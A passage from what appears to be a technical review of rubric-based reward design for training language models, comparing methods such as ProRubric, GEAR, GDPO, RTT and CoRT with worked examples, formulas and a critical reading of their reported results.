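Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage, so the recovery wasn't just a result of learning less. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model restored appropriateness only by preventing learning. Shorter responses and different weights made almost no difference.

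ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost on appropriateness, which leaves it 17.3 points below the untrained model. It still adds the groups' rewards together, so extra material still raises the total, and its responses average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the remaining gap in appropriateness a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the coverage criteria. However, supervised training on example answers from the same dataset scored higher than ProRubric on both appropriateness (66.3) and, slightly, HealthBench coverage, although it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam test, by 5.7 points.

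In medicine, ProRubric's grouping has no clear advantage over asking the judge for one overall score, the variant that did better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Its advantage is clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the overall score and word-for-word grouping each recovered at most 3.2. The effect of the weighted sum also varies by domain. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

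An experiment without any training suggests the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points and deleting the recommendation lowered it by the same amount.

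### Dependencies between criteria

ProRubric treats all criteria in a group alike. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead records which criteria depend on which. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt before training. The judge gives each criterion a score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the response meets it. GEAR then lowers the score if the conditions it depends on, its parents in the graph, are unlikely to hold:

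$$\hat q_j=p_j\prod_{k\in\mathrm{Pa}(j)}\big(\hat q_k+(1-\hat q_k)\lambda_{kj}\big),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_j s_j\hat q_j}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0}s_j}$$

The factor $\lambda_{kj}$ is the share of the score that remains when parent $k$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion for explaining why a partial correction is safer might depend strongly on the criterion for recommending the reduced dose. A response that gives the explanation but recommends the full dose would then earn 0.8 of the explanation's 4 points. If the judge were evenly split on whether the response recommended the reduced dose, the explanation would earn 2.4 points.

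Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with the weighted sum and with hard gating, which removes all credit when a parent fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

They also report that GEAR removed 96.5 per cent of the credit that the weighted sum had given to criteria whose conditions failed, and that it improved each of three existing training pipelines by 5.5 to 6.5 points. One of those pipelines, RaR-Explicit with Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 59.6 before the change, although it also uses a weighted sum. Other details of the training set-up can therefore matter as much as the rule for combining scores.

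Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, whereas ProRubric's all-or-nothing groups did better. A likely reason is that hard gating combines separate verdicts, so if the judge is wrong about a parent, every criterion that depends on it loses its credit. ProRubric's judge reads the whole group and decides once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested partial credit within each group and found no clear difference, so the all-or-nothing scoring is probably not what helps.

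### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even a plain average can favour some criteria over others. Some judges return a continuous score instead of a yes or no, usually the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score of responses that truly meet it and the average score of those that don't:

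$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}[D_j\mid Y_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[D_j\mid Y_j=0]$$

$D_j$ is the judge's score and $Y_j$ the correct verdict. A judge that is more decisive about one criterion gives it a larger gain and so more influence on the reward. If $N_a$ is the number of criteria that response $a$ truly meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, the difference in reward between two responses is

$$R_a-R_b=\frac{\bar\Delta\,(N_a-N_b)}{M}+\frac1M\sum_j(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(Y_{aj}-Y_{bj})+E_{ab}$$

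The first term favours the response that meets more criteria. The second depends on whether those criteria have large or small gains, and $E_{ab}$ contains the remaining variation in the scores.

For example, suppose a judge gives −2 to each unmet criterion, 8 to criterion 1 when it is met, and 2 to criteria 2 and 3 when they are met. Meeting criteria 1, 2 and 3 then raises their scores by 10, 4 and 4 respectively. A response that meets only criterion 1 averages 1.33, higher than the 0.67 for a response that meets only criteria 2 and 3.

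Rescaling the scores to make all gains equal made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with known verdicts, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain magnifies their random variation.

Fan and colleagues therefore clip extreme scores. They divide the scores in a response group into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. In the example the medians are −2 and 2, so the 8 becomes 2 and the response that meets two criteria ranks first. On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2 per cent.

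The gain from clipping was larger in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped ones, averaged over three seeds. This comparison doesn't include ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show whether clipping beats the standard reward.

Yes-or-no verdicts have unequal gains too, because a judge recognises some criteria less reliably than others. A criterion's weight in practice therefore differs from the weight a developer assigns. When Fan and colleagues replaced equal weights with PointRubric's official importance weights, the ordering improved in only four of ten settings.

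### Weights that follow the policy

The weights can also change as the policy learns. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi et al., 2026) introduces POW3R, which adjusts each criterion's weight according to how much its verdicts vary within the group of responses. A rule of this kind replaces the fixed weight $s_j$ with $u_js_j$ and recomputes $u_j$ for each group. For yes-or-no verdicts, the natural measure of variation is the variance, $\bar z_j(1-\bar z_j)$, which is largest when half the responses meet the criterion and zero when the criterion is inactive.

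Because inactive criteria carry no credit, reweighting can only shift influence among the active ones and keep the inactive ones from shrinking the advantages.

The measured benefit of POW3R is small. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 61.1 per cent across the seven benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the standard method and 64.5 for their own CoCA. POW3R beat the standard method on five benchmarks, with its largest gain (2.2 points) on ResearchQA, but scored 1.4 points lower on MedQA. Its average lead over the standard method is about three times the standard deviation between seeds that they report for that method.

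*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar effect in a separate comparison, where POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO. The paper's own method, which predicts each criterion's difficulty from its wording, beat GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8.

### Normalising each criterion separately

GRPO usually adds up the verdicts and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Group reward-decoupled normalisation first standardises each reward across the group and then adds the results. Applied to a weighted rubric, it gives

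$$A_i=\sum_j s_j\,\frac{z_{ij}-\bar z_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on criterion $j$. A final step puts the advantages from all the prompts in the batch on a common scale.

In the earlier example with weights 5, 3 and 2, this changes nothing important. Half of the responses meet each criterion, so every $\sigma_j$ is 0.5 and the credits of $y_1$ and $y_2$ still cancel. The result is different if $y_3$ fails criterion 1, so that only $y_1$ meets it. The last column below divides the weights by 10 and omits the final scaling:

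| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.37 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.125 | +0.21 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.19 |
| $y_4$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.175 | −0.39 |

The weighted sum ranks $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. Separate normalisation favours $y_1$ because it passed a criterion that every other response failed. Rare successes therefore count for more, which helps if they are real and hurts if the judge made a mistake. In a group of eight, a single mistaken pass on a criterion that all the others fail would receive 2.65 times the criterion's weight. A rule that gives more weight to criteria with more variation has the opposite effect, favouring criteria that about half the responses pass.

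Liu and colleagues tested the method with two or three rewards at a time, not with rubrics. On a tool-calling test, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. When they only removed the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, the model never learned the required format.

They also found that lowering the weight of an easy reward often failed to stop a model from pursuing it and neglecting a harder one. In their mathematics experiments, the easy reward was for staying under a length limit. They tried giving it only for correct answers, much as GEAR makes one criterion conditional on another. With their method, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

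Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that such methods don't carry over directly to rubrics, because the number and meaning of the criteria change from prompt to prompt. Normalising within each group avoids this problem, since it compares only responses to the same prompt under the same rubric. The problem returns in the final scaling, where a prompt with many active criteria tends to produce larger totals and so counts for more. *APE* (2026) already uses the method with a list of test points scored by a model, though for a model that writes image prompts.

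### Training on one category at a time

Lan and colleagues avoid adding up the whole rubric by training on one part of it at a time. They sort HealthBench's criteria into five categories: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the data, only one category $C_m$ counts towards the reward:

$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{\sum_{j\in C_m}s_jz_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in C_m}s_j}$$

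In the four-response example, suppose criterion 1 measures accuracy and the other two measure completeness. In the accuracy pass, $y_1$ has an advantage of +0.5 and $y_2$ has an advantage of −0.5. The signs are reversed in the completeness pass. Under the full sum, both responses had zero advantage.

The full advantage is the weighted average of the category advantages, so these pushes would still cancel if the policy didn't change between passes and each category counted in proportion to its weight. Alternating can help only because the policy changes between passes, because GRPO rescales each category's rewards separately, or because the schedule gives categories shares of the training that don't match their weights.

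Another explanation, from Lan and colleagues, is that averaging categories reduces the variance of the reward. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the full reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for single categories. However, their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in scale, so lower variance alone can't explain the improvement.

On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, alternating raised the score from 0.690 to 0.716 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.762 to 0.788 for Qwen3-14B, averaged over five seeds. The order of the categories also affected the score. The 4B model scored 0.712 with random fixed orders and 0.738 when Lan and colleagues tried all five categories on a 20 per cent sample of the data before each pass and chose the best. These trials take as much computing as a full pass, so they roughly double the computing required.

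### Rejecting a whole group of responses

Rubrics can also determine whether to train on a group of responses at all. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this rubric gating in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*. They check the final answers against essential criteria and accept or discard the whole group. They avoid scoring the criteria because noisy verdicts and unreliable weights compound when added, and because repeating each judgement to reduce the noise takes a lot of compute.

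The reward for accepted groups is based on a reference answer. It measures the probability the model assigns to that answer's tokens after its own reasoning, with extra weight on tokens whose probability depends most on the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a token-level reward, but the tokens are those of the reference answer, and each response still receives a single number.

Gating is useful because GRPO only compares responses with one another. If all of them are poor, the best one still gets a positive advantage. Discarding the group prevents that, but the policy then learns nothing from a prompt on which it fails the essential criteria. Xu and colleagues report that their full method reached the target performance two to three times faster than the baselines. That figure reflects the combined effect of the new reward and the gating.

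### One advantage for every token

All these rules produce a single advantage $A_i$ for each response. They can change its size or sign, but they cannot give one passage a positive advantage and another a negative one, which the ten-token version of $y_3$ requires.

Stricter rules can even spread blame more widely. Suppose a medical response correctly tells the patient to call an ambulance, but only after several paragraphs of general advice. If this triggers a failure clause in ProRubric and gives the response a negative advantage, training makes both the general advice and the correct referral less likely.

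## Rubrics to Tokens: a trained model that finds the relevant tokens

To give different passages different advantages, a program must identify which tokens each verdict concerns. *Rubrics to Tokens* does this with a relevance discriminator, a second language model that estimates how relevant each token in a response is to one criterion. The full method, RTT, uses these estimates to add a token-level term to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

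Trained token scorers are older than rubric-based training. *TLCR* (2024), a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a discriminator to distinguish good tokens from bad ones and uses its confidence as each token's reward. RTT's discriminator only has to find the relevant passage, because the judge's verdict already shows whether the response met the criterion.

### Training the discriminator

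The discriminator receives a short instruction, one criterion and the response, but not the user's question or the verdict. For each token $t$, it returns a probability $p_t$ that the token is relevant. RTT builds it from Qwen3-4B-Base for Qwen policies and from Llama3.2-3B-Base for a Llama policy, probably because the two model families split text into tokens differently.

The training data start from 22,656 examples in the Tulu 3 collection and 16,969 in HiR-16K, a set of prompts with many constraints. Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote responses to the HiR-16K prompts. The discriminator also needs to see responses that fail a criterion, and *Rubrics to Tokens* produces these in two ways:

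- **Minimal modification:** GPT-5.2 receives a response that meets a criterion and makes the smallest edit that breaks it.
- **Constraint omission:** Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers the prompt after the program has removed one criterion from the list.

The first method leaves most of the text unchanged, so the original and the rewrite differ almost only in the tokens that matter. The second produces failures closer to a policy's own. The full set has 62,714 examples.

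A language model then annotates each pair of criterion and response. It first decides whether the criterion applies to the whole response, as a limit on length does, or only to specific parts. For the second kind, it also decides whether the criterion requires something or forbids it. It then copies out the relevant passages word for word, and a program finds them in the response and labels their tokens 1 and all others 0. These rules give six cases:

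| Criterion | Tokens labelled 1 if the response meets it | Tokens labelled 1 if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to the whole response | All | All |
| Requires something specific | The passage that meets it | None |
| Forbids something specific | None | The offending passage |

With labels $l_t$, training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,l_t\log p_t+(1-l_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

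which is small when $p_t$ is close to the label and grows quickly when the discriminator is confident and wrong.

### What the labels leave out

RTT distinguishes between tokens in only two of the six cases. It can credit a passage that supplies something the prompt asked for, or penalize one that contains something forbidden. If a response leaves out a required element, no token is labelled relevant, and the penalty applies to the whole response.

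One of the paper's examples shows the effect. The prompt requires a response to begin with "My Answer:", but the response begins with "Answer:". The discriminator gives low relevance to every token, including those in the first word, where a reader would locate the error. In another example, a response that should be entirely in capitals switches to lower case halfway through a sentence. The discriminator marks every token as relevant, including those correctly in capitals.

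The discriminator doesn't always follow the labelling rules. When a response had to state that human emissions cause global warming but blamed the Sun, the discriminator marked the false statement, although the rules would label no tokens in this case. Marking the false statement is useful for training. The same behaviour would help with the bicarbonate reply, where the rules label no tokens for the failed dose criterion even though the reply recommends 780 mEq. But we can't predict from the labels alone what the discriminator will do with a failed requirement.

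### From one verdict to token advantages

Write $p_{ijt}$ for the relevance of token $t$ in response $i$ to criterion $j$. RTT turns the verdict into +1 for a pass or −1 for a fail and multiplies it by the relevance:

$$r_{ijt}=(2z_{ij}-1)\,p_{ijt}$$

It then standardises these token rewards within the response, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Because the verdict is the same for every token, it only sets the sign:

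$$a_{ijt}=(2z_{ij}-1)\,\frac{p_{ijt}-\bar p_{ij}}{\mathrm{std}_t(p_{ijt})}$$

Finally, RTT averages over the $M$ criteria and adds half the result to the usual group-relative advantage:

$$\hat A_{it}=A_i+0.5\cdot\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_{ijt}$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three criteria, one of which forbids the word "ride". The other two apply to the whole response. A ten-token response uses "ride" once and meets the other two criteria:

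1. The verdict on the forbidden word is a fail, so its sign is −1.
2. If the discriminator gives "ride" a relevance of 1 and the other nine tokens 0, the token rewards are −1 and 0.
3. Their mean is −0.1 and their standard deviation 0.3, so standardising gives −3 for "ride" and +0.33 for each of the others.
4. The other two criteria contribute nothing, for reasons explained below. Averaging over three criteria leaves −1 and +0.11.
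5. Halving gives −0.5 and +0.06, which RTT adds to $A_i$.

If $A_i$ is +0.3, "ride" gets −0.2 and the other tokens get +0.36, so training discourages "ride" and reinforces the rest. If $A_i$ is +1, "ride" gets +0.5, so training still reinforces it, but less than the other tokens. RTT can therefore reverse the sign for a token but doesn't always do so, and the more criteria a prompt has, the smaller the correction from each.

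The token-level terms add up to zero over the response, so the average advantage per token remains $A_i$. However, they don't distribute the criterion credits $A_{ij}$ from the standard method, because RTT doesn't compare the token-level verdict with the rest of the group. If all eight responses contain "ride", the criterion is inactive and provides no training signal under plain GRPO, but RTT still lowers the word's probability in every response. This helps when the all-or-nothing rule makes rewards sparse, as long as the training program doesn't discard groups with equal scores.

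The same property is a drawback when all eight responses meet a criterion. RTT keeps making the relevant passages more likely and the other tokens less likely, even though the policy has little room left to improve on that criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports that RTT's policy chose tokens less randomly during training than the scalar baseline did, and attributes this to a more precise signal. Repeatedly reinforcing passages that already meet the criterion could also contribute. Because a token's relevance depends on the token itself, RTT is also open to the bias in the earlier example of "also" and "moreover".

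### When every token is equally relevant

If all tokens have the same relevance to a criterion, each token's relevance equals the mean and the numerator of $a_{ijt}$ is zero. A criterion on tone or total length therefore has no token-level effect, whatever the verdict, and influences training only through $A_i$. The same is true when a required element is missing or the response avoids a forbidden one, since all the labels are then 0. This seems a sensible default, because RTT uses uniform broadcast when it has no information about location.

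A trained discriminator rarely gives exactly equal probabilities, though. Suppose a criterion applies to the whole text, and half the tokens get a relevance of 0.98 and the other half 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so standardising gives −1 and +1, the same values as if half the tokens had been irrelevant and the other half fully relevant. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns small errors into full-sized advantages, unless the program adds a large enough constant to the denominator.

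Standardising also makes the size of a correction depend on how much other text is in the response. A single offending word gets −3 in a response of ten tokens, −9.95 in one of a hundred and about −20 in one of four hundred.

### Why not standardise across the group?

GRPO compares responses, so the obvious alternative is to pool the token rewards of all responses in the group and standardise them together for each criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* objects that long responses then dominate. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens out of $N$ in the group, and its average token reward for the criterion is $\bar r_{ij}$, the pooled mean is

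$$\mu_j=\sum_i\frac{T_i}{N}\,\bar r_{ij}$$

Each response contributes to the mean in proportion to its length. The paper shows that the same applies to the standard deviation, so for a very short response, both values depend almost entirely on the other responses.

Suppose a group has two responses, one of 900 tokens and one of 100, and the average token reward is +0.5 for the response that passes and −0.5 for the one that fails. If the long response fails, the mean over all 1,000 tokens is −0.4, and the long response's tokens are on average only 0.1 below it. If the short response fails, the mean is +0.4, and its tokens are on average 0.9 below. The long response is therefore penalized too lightly for failing, at one-ninth as much per token as the short one. The short response gets advantages of larger magnitude in both cases, so the formula doesn't quite match the description in *Rubrics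 to Tokens*, which says the effect suppresses the signal from shorter responses.

For Qwen3-4B, standardising within each response scored higher than pooling on all four tests, including 34.7 against 31.0 per cent on IFBench and 47.5 against 44.7 on AdvancedIF. Averaged over the four tests, pooling scored about one point lower than uniform broadcast, so a poor normalisation can cancel the benefit of knowing the relevant tokens. Across the three policies, pooling beat standardising within each response only for Llama3.2-3B on MulDimIF, by 69.4 to 68.6.

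### Results on instruction following

*Rubrics to Tokens* trained three policies for 500 steps, with eight responses per prompt: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. For each policy it compared RTT with uniform broadcast under both the all-or-nothing rule and the share of criteria met. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with the all-or-nothing rule, as the percentage of prompts on which the response met every criterion:

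| Test | Before training | Uniform broadcast | RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.40 | 82.99 | 85.21 |
| IFBench | 30.95 | 32.99 | 34.69 |
| MulDimIF | 56.08 | 74.25 | 76.75 |
| AdvancedIF | 44.31 | 47.29 | 47.48 |

On MulDimIF, broadcasting the scalar reward uniformly accounts for 18.2 of the 20.7 points gained, and RTT adds the remaining 2.5. Some of the training data came from MulDimIF, so a large gain there is expected. On AdvancedIF, RTT's advantage is only 0.2 points under this rule, but 2.4 points when measured by the share of criteria met.

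*Rubrics to Tokens* reports that, across all experiments, RTT beats the "strongest RL baselines" by an average of 2.50 points in the share of prompts with every criterion met and 1.64 points in the share of individual criteria met. These figures match the published scores only if each RTT run is compared with the scalar run that used the same combination rule. Comparing the better RTT run with the better scalar run on each test gives smaller gains of about 1.8 and 1.5 points.

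One failed baseline also raises RTT's average gain, which falls from 2.50 to about 2.1 without this comparison. In the baseline run, Llama3.2-3B was rewarded for the share of criteria it met, with the same credit given to every token. Its accuracy on the training prompts collapsed, and it finished with 56.9 per cent on MulDimIF, compared with 66.3 per cent for RTT. The paper takes this as evidence that token-level credit stabilises training, which is plausible but rests on one run of each method.

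### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Some of the differences amount to very few prompts. Every IFBench score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 294, slightly fewer than the full 300. On this count, uniform broadcast solved 97 prompts and RTT solved 102, so RTT's gain of 1.7 points amounts to five prompts. A score near 33 per cent on 294 prompts has a standard error of about 2.7 points. *Rubrics to Tokens* states that its scores average five responses per prompt, but such averages would rarely all match whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that the IFBench scores come from single responses.

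The paper does not report how much its results vary between training seeds. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some indication in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, where they trained the same two Qwen policies on part of HiR-16K with several seeds. On IFBench, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the policy and method. With plain GRPO, their Qwen3-4B scored 35.7 per cent there, above RTT's 34.7, although the training data and settings differ. On IFEval, the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, so RTT's gain of 2.2 points is harder to attribute to chance.

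RTT is ahead in all 42 matched comparisons, which cover three policies, two combination rules and seven scores for each run. The comparisons aren't independent, since each set of seven scores describes the same pair of trained models. If RTT had no real advantage, it would still win all six pairs by chance one time in 64. The evidence is slightly weaker than this because the experiment that supports a weight of 0.5 for the token-level term used three of the four test sets. An improvement of one or two points is therefore likely, but the individual differences on IFBench and AdvancedIF don't establish much.

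### Random and poorly labelled weights

To check that the location of the credit matters, *Rubrics to Tokens* replaced the discriminator's output for Qwen3-4B with random numbers between 0 and 1. It also tried a "greedy" discriminator, which learned from a simpler annotation prompt that asks for the most relevant passages without the classification of criteria:

| Relevance weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
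|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.43 | 32.99 | 61.75 | 46.50 |
| Uniform | 82.99 | 32.99 | 74.25 | 47.29 |
| Greedy labels | 85.03 | 30.95 | 75.08 | 46.20 |
| RTT labels | 85.21 | 34.69 | 76.75 | 47.48 |

Random weights lowered the IFEval score by 12.6 points, to well below that of the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues saw similar damage when they moved CoCA's weights to random positions, so both experiments indicate that credit in the wrong places is worse than credit spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues' control is stricter because it keeps the same advantages and changes only their positions. RTT's random weights also have a different distribution from the discriminator's output, so part of the drop may come from more noise.

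The IFBench figures may be unreliable. The random and uniform rows have the same IFBench score to two decimal places, and the same share of individual criteria met, 35.52 per cent. It would be strange for noise to lower the IFEval score by 12.6 points and leave IFBench exactly unchanged. The greedy row also matches the results for pooled standardisation in four of seven scores, although those come from a different experiment. These matches could be coincidences, especially on a small test set, but they could also be copying errors.

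If the greedy figures are right, the labelling rules matter as much as the discriminator. Greedy labels give an average of 59.3 per cent over the four tests, within 0.1 points of uniform broadcast, while the full rules give 61.0. The policy thus depends on which passages another model marks as relevant, and a mistake in the annotation rules affects every later training run. The paper tests the labels by their effect on training and shows a few examples, so it is unclear how often they agree with a human reader.

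### Cost and scope

Running the discriminator adds little to training compute. A 500-step run with Qwen3-4B took 1,511 GPU-hours, 8.5 per cent more than the 1,393 for uniform broadcast. Generating responses took more than three-quarters of the total. The discriminator only processes finished responses and isn't trained during this stage, so it needs no gradients.

The figure excludes the preparation, in which large models write and annotate tens of thousands of responses and the discriminator trains on them for four epochs (passes through the data). Zhu and colleagues object to this extra supervision and computation, as do Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *AnchorCredit*. Several later methods, including *CoRT*, take their relevance weights from the policy itself, which removes the preparation but doesn't necessarily make training faster. Li and colleagues use the policy's attention to link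 its reasoning to the fields of a structured answer, and extracting that attention takes 13.5 per cent of each training step. The discriminator takes 7.8 per cent of RTT's GPU-hours, but the two systems run on different software, so the comparison is rough.

RTT's experiments cover only instruction following, with equally weighted criteria. On other tasks, the paper compares RTT only with the untrained model. Qwen3-4B improved from 87.2 to 91.8 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and fell from 69.6 to 66.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without scores for uniform broadcast, we can't tell whether the token-level term caused either change. Medical and scientific rubrics would be a harder test, because most of their criteria require the response to explain or recommend something, and RTT's labels mark no tokens when a response leaves that out. *Rubrics to Tokens*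 describes building a discriminator that works across such tasks without new annotation as an open problem.

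## CoRT: comparing token likelihoods with and without the rubric

RTT trains a second model to find the tokens that a verdict concerns, whereas CoRT (July 2026) uses the policy itself. If a criterion influenced a token, removing that criterion from the prompt should change the token's probability.

### Replaying a response

In instruction following, the criteria are part of the user's prompt, so the policy has them in view when it writes. *CoRT* keeps the finished response fixed and computes the probability of each token twice, once with the original prompt and once with a matched prompt that lacks the criteria. It calls this counterfactual replay. With $c$ for the criteria and $x$ for the rest of the prompt, the contrast for token $t$ of response $i$ is

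$$\delta_{it}=\log\pi(y_{it}\mid x,c,y_{i,<t})-\log\pi(y_{it}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

In the earlier example of a prompt that forbids the word "ride", suppose the policy gives "ride" a probability of 0.02 with the rule in the prompt and 0.30 without it. The contrast is $\log(0.02/0.30)$, about −2.7. If the rule raises the probability of "trip" from 0.15 to 0.45, the contrast for "trip" is about +1.1. A word that is equally likely with or without the rule has a contrast of zero.

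The contrast may locate some failures that RTT's labels miss. In the earlier example, where a response began with "Answer:" instead of "My Answer:", the rule should make "Answer" a much less likely first word, so the contrast should be strongly negative at the error. A missing warning in a medical answer is harder to locate because it could have gone in many places.

Replay also takes little extra compute. GRPO already computes the log-likelihoods under the original prompt for the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, so CoRT adds one forward pass and needs no extra responses, judge calls or token labels.

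### From contrast to weight

CoRT converts the contrasts into positive, bounded weights, normalises them within the response and multiplies the advantage by them:

$$\hat A_{it}=w_{it}A_i,\qquad w_{it}>0$$

If the weights average 1, the average advantage per token is still $A_i$.

The effect depends on how the sign of the contrast affects the weight. If only the size of the contrast matters, "ride" gets a large weight in every response, so training on a response with a high overall score reinforces the forbidden word more than any other. If a negative contrast always gives a small weight, training on a response with a low score penalises the forbidden word least.

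*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, gives an explicit formula that avoids both problems. It multiplies its own token contrast by the sign of the advantage, exponentiates the result and clips it. With CoRT's contrast in its place, the formula would be

$$\hat w_{it}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\exp(\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,\delta_{it}),\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big)$$

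Dividing each weight by the response's average then makes the mean weight 1. Before that division, "ride" has a weight of 0.8 in a response with a positive advantage and 1.2 in one with a negative advantage. In a ten-token response where the other contrasts are zero and $A_i$ is +0.3, "ride" gets an advantage of +0.24 and the other tokens get +0.31. The correction is small because no token can have more than 1.5 times the weight of another.

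Matching the sign introduces a bias like the one in the example of "also" and "moreover". Suppose the criteria make a word more likely but the word doesn't affect any verdict, and the response containing it is equally likely to have an advantage of +0.3 or −0.3. Before normalisation, the formula gives the word +0.36 when the advantage is positive and −0.24 when it is negative, an average of +0.06 instead of zero. The policy therefore drifts towards the wording it would use with the criteria in the prompt, even where the verdicts don't reward that wording.

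### A large gain and a small one

*CoRT* reports an average gain of 4.4 percentage points over GRPO with the same model and reward, across several instruction-tuned models and types of reward. CoRT beat GRPO in "the vast majority" of comparisons but was only "competitive" with trained token scorers. If those scorers did about as well as CoRT, they must also have gained several points, more than the 2.5 that *Rubrics to Tokens* reports for RTT. The size of the gain therefore seems to depend heavily on the baseline and the training set-up.

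Zhu and colleagues reproduced CoRT with Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions. They marked the responses with gpt-oss-120b, the judge used in training, and then marked the same responses again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Benchmark | Standard method | CoRT | Standard method, second judge | CoRT, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaR-Medicine | 65.0 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| HealthBench | 47.5 | 48.0 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
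| LLMEval-Med | 55.4 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| MedQA | 73.8 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| RaR-Science | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| ResearchQA | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.6 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| Average | 60.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.2 |

CoRT's average gain is 0.4 points with the first judge, less than twice the standard method's standard deviation between seeds. With the second judge, CoRT loses by 0.2 points. Most of the shortfall comes from GPQA-Diamond, where CoRT scored below the untrained model's 49.7. Without that test, CoRT would lead by 1.1 points with the first judge and 0.4 with the second. GPQA-Diamond is small, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

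A reproduction by the developers of a competing method may not show CoRT at its best. Zhu and colleagues chose a separate weight concentration for their method, CoCA, in each domain but don't describe a similar search for CoRT. The task also differs. The policy normally receives a medical question without its rubric, so the criteria did not shape the response as a user's instructions do. A rubric of seven or eight criteria also produces one combined contrast, so the likelihood of a word favoured by one criterion and discouraged by another may not change.

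### The limit of positive weights

A positive weight can't change the sign of an advantage. In the four-response example, $y_3$ has an advantage of +0.3, although its last two tokens fail criterion 3 and should get −0.5. At best, the clipped formula gives those two tokens a weight of 0.8 and the other eight 1.2. After normalisation, the two tokens still get +0.21 and the others +0.32. Wider bounds could bring the two tokens' advantages closer to zero but never below it. The policy still learns nothing from $y_1$, whose advantage is zero.

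Zhu and colleagues make the same objection, and one of their experiments indicates how much this limitation lowers the score. They replaced CoCA's separate weights for each criterion with a single shared set, applied to the overall advantage as in CoRT. The average score was 61.7 per cent, 1.4 points above uniform broadcast but 2.8 below full CoCA.

*Using Experience Twice* (2026), a method for agents that act over many steps, avoids the limit by adding the contrast instead of multiplying by a weight:

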